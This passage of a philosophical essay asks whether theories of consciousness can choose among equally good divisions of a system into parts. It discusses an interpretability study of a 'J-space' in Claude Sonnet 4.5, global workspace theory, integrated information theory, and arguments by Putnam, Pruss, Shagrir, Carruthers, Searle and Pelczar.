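> *J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, and *h*′ is the stream in the final layer at that position or a later one. The model has a fixed rule that turns the final layer into a score for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Combining *J* with this rule gives one direction in the chosen layer for every token. Moving the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. The *J-space* consists of all activations we can build by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

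These directions can affect the model's answer even when it doesn't say the word. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

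Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as we would expect if different processes all read the same item. The swap worked less reliably across a larger set of topics, where the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

The J-space also seems to be selective. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Deleting the ten most active directions at each position, across many layers, reduced the model's accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice tests and sentiment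 judgments barely changed.

Some results also bear on competition and capacity. When the researchers blended the names of two countries into one input, the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any one position across all the layers in the relevant range, and only one or two at a single layer.

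### Could the method find a workspace anywhere?

We can calculate *J* for any network of this type, even before training, so every such network has a J-space by definition. If having a J-space were the evidence for a workspace, the method would be as permissive as Putnam's.

But the evidence comes from the swaps, which leave the researchers much less freedom than the maps in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. *J* is linear, and nobody adjusted it to make the swaps succeed. An untrained network contains no information about how many legs a spider has, and *J* could not supply it. It would still be worth running the swaps on untrained networks, as Sutter and colleagues did with their maps. The deletions are also reassuring, because removing the apparent variable for carrying a one in Llama made almost no difference, whereas Claude could hardly answer two-step questions without its J-space.

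Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with other parts of the same activations. They constructed a representation of each unspoken step by a different method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, against 28% for the remainder. When they also kept the relevant J-space values fixed, so that the remainder couldn't influence the answer through the J-space, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

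To test for broadcasting, the researchers measured how strongly the next layer's network amplifies different directions. In the middle layers, it amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. They also selected the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best passed on J-space contents. Removing these heads reduced the rate at which the model detected a concept they had planted in its activations from 54% to 9% of trials. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

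Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long doubt that these measurements establish a single workspace. They distinguish three increasingly strong claims. The first is that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, and they think the evidence for this is strong. The second is that these representations form one stream, with shared mechanisms that control which representations enter and what happens to them afterwards. The third is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connected to a set of modules.

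They point out that the J-space directions may have little in common apart from how the researchers found them. The method selects directions that affect the output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the network too. Some might influence arithmetic and others creative writing, by separate routes. The special attention heads don't rule this out, because their scores are averages, and a head could score well by passing on only some of the contents. The "France" swap worked across several questions, which is some evidence against completely separate routes, but it doesn't establish that *all* the contents share the same routes.

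The boundary of the J-space is also partly a matter of choice. A layer has more directions than dimensions, so we can write the same activations as a sum of directions in many ways. To get a definite list of contents, the researchers must decide how many directions to allow, and they describe this number as somewhat arbitrary. The contents also depend on the model's vocabulary. "Dog" and "DOG" can be different tokens, while "sheepdog" may not have a token of its own. Butlin and colleagues therefore expect that a real workspace, if there is one, would only partly overlap with the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate and incomplete.

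### A workspace without modules

Dehaene and his fellow neuroscientist Lionel Naccache are more enthusiastic, calling the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They write that a transformer starts out without a separation between encapsulated modules and a workspace, and that "such a distinction appears with training".

The study doesn't support the part of this claim about modules. Gurnee and colleagues say that language models have no obviously separable input processors, and they report no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions. They show that many heads and neurons respond to the J-space, but global workspace theory requires a broadcast to modules, and those heads and neurons could belong to many modules or to just one.

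The J-space has no location of its own either. Dehaene and Naccache note that it consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts special neurons with long connections in the brain. They regard this as an implementation detail that hardly matters for machines. That seems right, because different signals can share the same units. But if the workspace doesn't have separate units, the modules may not either, and then we can't find them from the network's wiring diagram. They could be further sets of directions in the same activations, and there are a great many ways to choose those.

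Butlin and his co-authors don't think it matters much whether language models have every feature in the theory. They are also unsure whether the human brain has a set of modules that all receive the same broadcast. If they are right to doubt this, we could do without modules and say only that conscious representations are those available for many uses. We would then not need to identify modules, but we would still have to say what counts as a separate use.

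### How far the theory reaches

This last problem also affects Daniel Dennett's version of the theory. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) contrasts it with Dehaene's. For Dehaene, a representation either enters the workspace completely and becomes available to all the relevant processes, or doesn't enter at all. For Dennett, there is no single workspace, and consciousness is more like fame, which comes in degrees. A representation can influence some processes without influencing others. Dennett therefore doesn't have to find a workspace, but he still has to count processes, because a representation's fame depends on how many of them it can reach.

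Schwitzgebel uses the word "module" without committing to a strict meaning. His main doubts are about whether global workspace theory is true. You may have a faint experience of your feet in your shoes all day, although that information isn't available for much else. This is hard to check, because asking yourself about your feet may produce the experience, just as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. Conversely, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues may influence everything about a talk without being conscious from moment to moment.

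Schwitzgebel argues that even if global workspace theory were true of all humans, we would have no good reason to apply it to everything else. The theory isn't true by definition, since we can imagine consciousness outside a workspace. And evidence from humans, or even from all vertebrates, comes from a narrow range of systems. Dehaene and two colleagues suggested in 2017 that a machine with the right functions would be conscious. On the simplest version of the theory, a self-driving car would be conscious if it had several input and output modules, a memory and a central hub. Schwitzgebel remarks that anyone who doubts this can't straightforwardly accept that version.

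His octopus example connects this doubt with the problem of modules. Much of an octopus's processing is spread throughout its body and often runs quite independently, without reliably coming together in one center. We could count each arm as a module, or as a system with modules of its own. Even if neuroscientists established exactly which parts of a human brain have to share information for a person to be conscious, they couldn't infer from that which way to count the arms.

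## What theories of consciousness can do if several divisions are equally good

Either an octopus feels something when its arm is injured or it doesn't, and the way a neuroscientist counts its modules can't make the difference. The simplest argument against architectural criteria starts from this thought:

1. Whether a system is conscious doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.
2. Which functional parts a system has depends on how someone divides it.
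3. If consciousness consisted in having certain functional parts in a certain arrangement, then whether a system is conscious would depend on how someone divides it.

It follows that consciousness doesn't consist in having such parts.

The second premise is too strong. Causal tests and limits on complexity exclude most divisions, including the buckets and the list-keeping boxes. But the argument needs only one system with two good divisions that lead to different answers. The two pendulums joined by a spring are such a system for any theory that requires a loop between parts. Their angles *x* and *y* affect each other, but the sum *s* and difference *d* of those angles do not.

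The third premise needs more support, because a theory can stay independent of observers even if several divisions are equally good. The pendulums have a good division that contains a loop, whoever looks at them. A theory can therefore require that *some* good division has the right parts, that *all* good divisions do, or that the *best* one does. Someone who dislikes all three options can deny that an arrangement of parts is enough for consciousness.

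### A rule that picks one division

Putnam's 1967 version of functionalism included a rule about parts. He proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has a certain kind of functional organization, and added that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have that kind of organization. He wanted to exclude swarms of bees. A swarm might have the right organization as a whole, but if the individual bees can feel pain, the swarm doesn't count as a further creature in pain.

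If we may divide systems however we like, Putnam's clause implies that no one can feel pain. Suppose your brain has the required organization. We can count as one part the variable that gives the state of your brain, and as another the variable that gives the state of your brain together with the position of your left little toe. Both variables go through the right transitions, as long as we ignore the toe in the second. Both parts therefore meet the condition, so the clause implies that you can't feel pain. We could require the parts to vary independently, but then the clause would depend on a test of real parts that it doesn't supply.

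The clause also causes problems with parts that nobody would call artificial. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, imagines replacing a tiny component of his brain with a homunculus, a small conscious creature that reliably does the same job. A functionalist should say that Pruss goes on thinking, since the job still gets done. But then one mind contains another, and a rule that excludes the larger one gives the wrong answer.

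Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, has a more elaborate rule. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Start with units that an experimenter could observe and manipulate, each with at least two states.
2. For any set of these units, work out how much its present state reveals about its own previous and next states.
3. Find the cut through the set that destroys the least of this information. The amount lost is a measure of how far the set forms a whole.
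4. Compare the set with all sets that overlap it, and with coarser and finer descriptions of the same units. Only the one with the highest value is conscious.

The last step settles the boundary of a conscious system and its grain, meaning whether its units are, say, single neurons or groups of neurons. It also gives a better result for the homunculus than Putnam's clause does. If the homunculus has a higher value than any set that includes it, the rest of Pruss's brain can still be a separate conscious system. But if Pruss's whole brain has the higher value, the homunculus stops being conscious merely because it has started working as part of that brain.

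The rule seems to break the ties in our earlier examples. It selects the loop labelling of the wheel over the binary one, because the binary labelling gives a one-way chain, which has a Φ of zero. It also selects the pendulums' angles over *s* and *d*, because *s* and *d* don't interact, so a cut between them destroys nothing.

The angles may not beat every other pair, however. Keep *x*, but replace *y* with *v* = *y* − 2*x*. The pendulums then follow these rules:

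> *x*″ = −(*a* − *b*)*x* + *bv*
>
> *v*″ = −(*a* + 3*b*)*v* − 3*bx*

With the original angles, each variable affects the other with strength *b*. Now one of these influences is three times as strong. If we use *y* − 10*x*, it is 99 times as strong, and we can make it as strong as we like by subtracting larger multiples of *x*. Φ doesn't just measure the strength of these influences, so it might not grow in the same way. But this gives us reason to doubt that a search through all possible variables would pick out a thing's ordinary parts.

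Tononi and his colleagues take certain physical units as given and allow coarser units only if each consists of whole smaller ones, rather than searching through all possible variables. This is sensible, but it means they make the most important decision about parts before applying their rule. The theory then needs a separate reason for starting with the angles rather than *s* and *d*. It isn't enough that an experimenter can manipulate the angles, because an experimenter can also manipulate *s* and *d*.

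Even with fixed units, the rule may not give a single answer. In a later paper on the theory's third version, Hanson and Walker examined the calculation's intermediate steps, which repeatedly require choosing the group of units that a given mechanism constrains most. Several groups often tie, and the definition had no rule for choosing between them, although the choice can change the final result. When they calculated every permissible result, they often found values of Φ both at zero and above zero for the same system. Tononi's group added rules for breaking ties in the fourth version, published in 2023. Exact ties are also probably rarer in a noisy brain than in a small network of logic gates, so this objection seems easier to answer than the one about the starting units.

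Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a different objection in 2019, the *unfolding argument*. A network with loops that runs for 100 steps can be replaced by a chain of 100 copies, each passing its results to the next copy instead of back to itself. For those 100 steps, the chain gives the same outputs as the original for every input, but it has no loops, so its Φ is zero. If the original outputs the report "I see red", so does the chain. Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment based on reports could show that one is conscious and the other isn't, and that theories that tie consciousness to causal structure are therefore either false or untestable.

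Marius Usher replied in 2021 that the two networks match only in their input-output function. They can differ in how their activity develops over time and in how they respond to damage. Other defenders answer that the theory starts from what each of us knows about our own experience, so reports are not its only evidence. Doerig and his co-authors doubt that this helps, because scientists can share what they know of their experience only by reporting it.

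The first reply has some force, since someone could tell the two networks apart by opening them up. It doesn't help with two divisions of one system. The angles and the pair *s* and *d* describe the same pendulums, so every possible measurement is consistent with both. There could still be indirect evidence for a rule for choosing between divisions, for instance if it correctly predicted when people lose consciousness under anesthesia. But if another rule led to the same predictions about people and to different divisions for octopuses or machines, this evidence wouldn't favor either rule.

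### Several minds in one system

If a system counts as conscious whenever some good division has the right parts, a system with two good divisions may have two minds. Chalmers accepts this. He associates a mind with a pair, a physical system and an automaton that it implements, so one physical system can have several minds. Shagrir reports Chalmers's example of a powerful future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once.

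Shagrir extends his example of gates that compute different things depending on which voltages we read as 1. Suppose that some automaton is sufficient for a mind. Shagrir thinks we could build it from such gates so that the same machine also implements a second automaton, with as many gates and as much memory. The second could be a different mind, or another instance of the same mind in a different state, so that one sees a red ball while the other sees a blue one. This is stranger than two programs running on one computer, because each program has its own data, while every physical event in Shagrir's machine would belong to both automata.

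Shagrir offers no proof, and gates with only three voltage levels can't do all of this. One of his examples is a gate that should compute "exactly one" if we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts, and "not both" if we draw it at 2.5 volts. If both inputs are at 3 volts, the output is between 2.5 and 5 volts. With the lower line, both inputs and the output then count as 1, but "not both" should give 0. A NOT gate has the same problem. An input of 3 volts counts as 0 with the higher line, so the output has to be above 5 volts, but it counts as 1 with the lower line, so the output has to be below 2.5 volts.

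A fourth level removes the difficulty:

| Voltage | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 to 10 | 1 | 0 |

Every combination of the two readings now has its own voltage level, so one wire carries two independent bits, and a suitable gate can process each bit however we like. The second reading treats the lowest and highest voltages as the same, which is slightly odd, but much less so than the bucket's catalog. The machine now resembles a room in which two radio stations are broadcasting, and if we accept that the stations are separate signals, it doesn't seem absurd to accept that the machine has two minds.

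Shagrir objects mainly to the situation of the additional minds. Suppose only the first reading controls the robot's arm. The second mind decides to wave, and perhaps believes it has waved, but it never affects the arm. Shagrir calls such minds deluded and epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects of their own. He considers whether a fixed connection to the arm could settle which automaton the machine implements. It could in this case, but another robot's arm might move a little at middle voltages and a lot at high ones. We could then sort its movements in two ways too.

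Pruss has a simpler way to multiply minds, which needs no special hardware. Suppose that functionalism is true and that the universe contains one conscious mind, *A*. We make a duplicate, *A*\*, far away, and both go through the same history. Intuitively, there are now two minds. But we can also treat each component of *A* and its counterpart in *A*\* as a single component of a third system. A pair is in state *s* if both its members are in *s*, and counts as broken if their states differ. The third system has the same organization and history as *A*, so functionalism implies that it is a third mind. With three systems instead of two, we can form three pairs and a triple, which makes seven minds, and with ten there are 1,023.

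Most of the tests from earlier sections don't exclude the third system. Its states are easy to describe, and it has no list of past inputs. We can also change both members of one pair without changing the other pairs.

A functionalist will probably answer that the third system isn't a single system, since its two halves don't interact. Pruss replies that each half matters to the whole, because a change in one component would break the pair. But a change in *A* makes the pair "broken" only because of how we defined the word, much as Socrates's death made his wife Xanthippe a widow even if no physical effect of it had yet reached her.

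Pruss therefore adds a crowd of observers. Each watches one pair and will blow up both minds if the two members of the pair ever differ. A mismatch would now have effects throughout the system, but none occurs, so the observers never act. It is hard to believe that they create another mind merely by watching, or that this mind vanishes when one of them falls asleep. The observers resemble the idle copies of Klara in Maudlin's machine Olympia. A functionalist who answered Maudlin by saying that idle structure can matter to consciousness can't easily dismiss the observers for being idle.

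In another version, Pruss starts with a single electronic mind and doubles every chip and wire, so that each component contains a red chip and a blue one that work in unison. Then he cuts the connections between red and blue one at a time, except where the machine interacts with the outside world. No single cut seems to end the original mind, yet after the last one there is a red mind and a blue mind, plus a third if the original still exists.

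Pruss's argument covers only deterministic systems. If a component of *A* enters one of two states at random with equal probability, its counterpart will enter the other state half the time, and the two will no longer correspond. A functionalist could avoid the argument by holding that every conscious mind needs some randomness, but Pruss finds it hard to see why randomness should help matter think.

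Integrated information theory avoids the result for the two unconnected copies, because separating them destroys no information. So a rule that requires interaction helps here, even if it doesn't settle every choice between good divisions. Without such a rule, a theory that accepts several minds has to explain why duplicating one person doesn't produce two additional minds.

### No fact of the matter

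A more cautious theory could say that a system is conscious if all good divisions have the right parts, and not conscious if none do. If only some do, there would be no fact about whether the system is conscious.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a similar view about animals, though his reason is that animals resemble us to different degrees, not that we can divide them in different ways. Black summarizes the argument in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness*. Carruthers thinks that global workspace theory is true of humans, whose workspace makes information available to memory, decision-making, reflection on one's own thoughts and other processes. Many animals have only some of these processes, so how similar they are to us depends on how much weight we give to each process, and nothing settles which weights are correct.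 Carruthers also holds that consciousness does not come in degrees, so he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether most animals are conscious. An animal would be conscious if it qualified on every reasonable weighting, but he suspects that few animals do, and perhaps none.

Carruthers rejects the idea that some part of the workspace matters most. He thinks a theory of consciousness has to explain why people find it hard to believe that an experience could be nothing more than a process in the brain. He thinks global workspace theory can explain this, because information in the workspace is available for reflection, and reflection gives us ways of thinking about our experiences that have no logical connection with our concepts of physical processes. Singling out a smaller set of capacities that we share with animals would add nothing to this explanation.

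Black's objection is that the argument would apply to other humans as well as to animals. Young children and people with cognitive disabilities also lack some capacities of a typical adult, and even typical adults differ from one another. If there is no correct way to measure an animal's similarity to me, there is no correct way to measure yours either, so there would be no fact about whether you are conscious, even though I know that I am.

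Carruthers could answer that the differences between typical adults are too small to matter on any reasonable weighting. That seems right, but the answer is less convincing for newborn babies and patients with severe brain injuries, whose consciousness doctors want to know about. Black adds that we can't rely only on what people tell us, because a theory also has to identify the humans who are not conscious, and some conscious patients can't report anything.

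Black's own solution is to argue that our concepts of experience have some connection with functions. He argues that we can tell, by reflecting on our experience, that it gives us a unified, constantly updated map of our bodies and surroundings, which guides our decisions. Researchers could use these functions to decide which features of the workspace matter most, which may help with Carruthers's question about weights. This helps less when a system has rival divisions, because we would still have to find the processes that make decisions and determine whether they receive one map or several. Black also proposes these functions only as necessary conditions, so a system could have them all without being conscious.

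This response is hard to extend to humans. If your brain had a workspace under one division but not under another equally good one, the theory would imply that there is no fact about whether you are conscious, and you could reasonably conclude that the theory is false. Anyone who accepts that there is no such fact in other cases therefore has to show that all good divisions of a waking human brain give the same result, and nobody has done this.

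### Denying that organization is enough

All these difficulties depend on the assumption that the right organization guarantees a mind, which Searle denies. He thinks having a mind is an intrinsic feature of a brain, produced by the brain's particular causal powers, whereas running a program isn't an intrinsic feature of anything. So he can accept that his wall implements a word processor, and even a program for thinking, and still deny that the wall thinks.

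Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, agrees that organization isn't sufficient but doesn't share Searle's view of minds. He sets out the usual argument against computational theories of mind as follows:

1. A bucket of water doesn't have a mind.
2. Implementing the right program is fundamental to the human brain's ability to think.
3. There is a mapping on which the bucket implements that program.
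4. Anything that implements the program has a mind.

These claims can't all be true. Most defenders of computational theories reject the third and look for a stricter definition of implementation. Schweizer keeps the most permissive definition, which counts any mapping as implementation, and rejects the fourth. He accepts that the bucket implements the program but doesn't think this matters.

He argues that other sciences don't rely on anything like the fourth claim. No simple condition guarantees that a collection of cells is a brain or that a mass of rock is a tectonic plate. Scientists apply these categories because they are useful, and they have to decide borderline cases. Similarly, a psychologist starts with abilities that need explaining, such as using language or planning a journey. Of the many programs a brain implements, she considers only those that match the physical processes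 leading from what people perceive to what they do. The bucket does nothing that needs a psychological explanation, so she never has to consider it.

Schweizer doesn't expect this to leave only one program. He compares the brain to a mechanical clock, which we can describe as a device for telling the time, a rough thermometer or a doorstop, depending on our interests. In his view, none of these descriptions is more fundamental to the object than the others.

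Schweizer's approach is a good defense of computational psychology, and a good answer to the worry that rival divisions make psychology impossible, because two useful descriptions can coexist. But Schweizer is concerned with cognitive abilities, which come in degrees, and he denies that being a cognitive system is an intrinsic property of anything. If we said the same about pain, whether an animal suffers would depend partly on which explanations scientists find useful. So his approach fits a theory of intelligence much better than a theory of experience.

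Biological views replace the sufficiency claim with something more definite. Block has argued that we can be sure of consciousness only in systems whose signals change from electrical to chemical form and back, as they do between neurons, and that it would be foolish to treat this fact as unimportant. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Block's position with that of Rosa Cao, who suggested in 2022 that only biological material may be able to carry out the functions a mind requires. On Cao's view, biology matters because of what it can do, while Block thinks it may contribute something beyond any function.

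Requiring conscious systems to be biological excludes walls, buckets and spreadsheets, whatever mappings they permit. But this doesn't necessarily determine which biological systems are conscious. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and like other neurons they use electrical and chemical signals, yet people can remain conscious after losing it. A biological theory therefore has to specify which neural processes matter. If it distinguishes them by how they are arranged, it will again need to identify parts, though it can start with cells and synapses instead of arbitrary variables.

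In the best-known argument against biological views, which Bishop adapted, someone replaces a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work. The person goes on speaking and acting as before. If biology is essential, their experience must fade or disappear at some point while they sincerely insist that nothing has changed. Defenders can accept this, but then they have to give up the idea that we would notice such a change in our own experience. Or they can deny that any artificial part could do everything a neuron does, which is closer to Cao's position. The argument then lacks a premise it needs, because we have no reason to expect the person to go on speaking and acting as before.

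### Leaving the inside of the brain out of it

By contrast, Pelczar makes the brain's internal arrangement irrelevant. He argues that a brain's experiences depend on how its output neurons respond to what has happened at its input neurons. He calls these two sets of neurons the brain's operational surface. On his view, beliefs and desires are properties of this surface, and a law of nature connects them with experience. Two systems with the same input-output properties therefore have the same experiences.

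If this is right, we don't need to know whether a brain or a machine has a workspace, and it doesn't matter how we divide its interior. If the angles and the pair *s* and *d* predict the same effects at the surface, they can't lead to different verdicts about consciousness.

Pelczar accepts the consequences. He imagines a being that has, instead of a brain, a computer with a giant lookup table stored in spreadsheets. He holds that if such a being existed and responded exactly as you do, it would have the same experiences as you.

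One of Pelczar's arguments is evolutionary. Natural selection gave us brains because of the behavior they make possible, and a brain's wiring affects behavior only by affecting its input-output properties. Since natural selection also gave us brains for thinking, Pelczar infers that thinking consists in having those properties. He acknowledges that this isn't conclusive, because thinking might instead be the way our brains produce the behavior, just as flapping is one way to fly.

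Pelczar's argument about experience adapts one by Chalmers. Suppose that spreadsheets replace only your visual cortex and exchange the same signals with the rest of your brain as the cortex did. Suppose also that a switch lets us alternate between the two. Flipping it doesn't alter your behavior, and on Pelczar's theory it doesn't alter your beliefs either, so you still believe that your visual experience is stable. Pelczar thinks that a sane and sober person couldn't be wrong about such a dramatic change, so he concludes that the experience must stay the same.

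This is persuasive while most of the brain remains in place, because we can imagine the rest would notice a difference. When spreadsheets replace everything between the surfaces, nothing is left that could notice one. Pelczar can still say the beliefs are unchanged, but only because he has already identified beliefs with input-output properties. Anyone who thinks Putnam's perfect actors are possible will probably reject this, since the actors are in pain even if their brains send their muscles the same signals as the brains of people who are not in pain.

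The problem of divisions also arises for surfaces. Pelczar imagines your brain removed from your body and placed inside a larger system. Devices around it translate signals from a body like the actor Jackie Chan's into signals your brain might normally receive, and translate your brain's responses into commands for that body, so that the whole system responds as Chan's brain would. Pelczar says there are two minds here. One belongs to the outer surface and understands Chinese, while the other belongs to the surface of your brain and falsely believes it is still living your life.

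If an inner surface can have a mind of its own, it isn't clear why we need the devices. Your brain without its outermost layer of input and output neurons also has a surface, since the next neurons inward receive signals from that layer and send signals back to it. The input-output properties of this surface are much like those of the whole brain. Pelczar holds that systems with similar input-output properties have correspondingly similar minds, so this smaller system should have a mind almost exactly like yours, and removing another layer should reveal one more. Pelczar could say that only the outermost surface counts, but then the brain inside Chan's system wouldn't have a mind.
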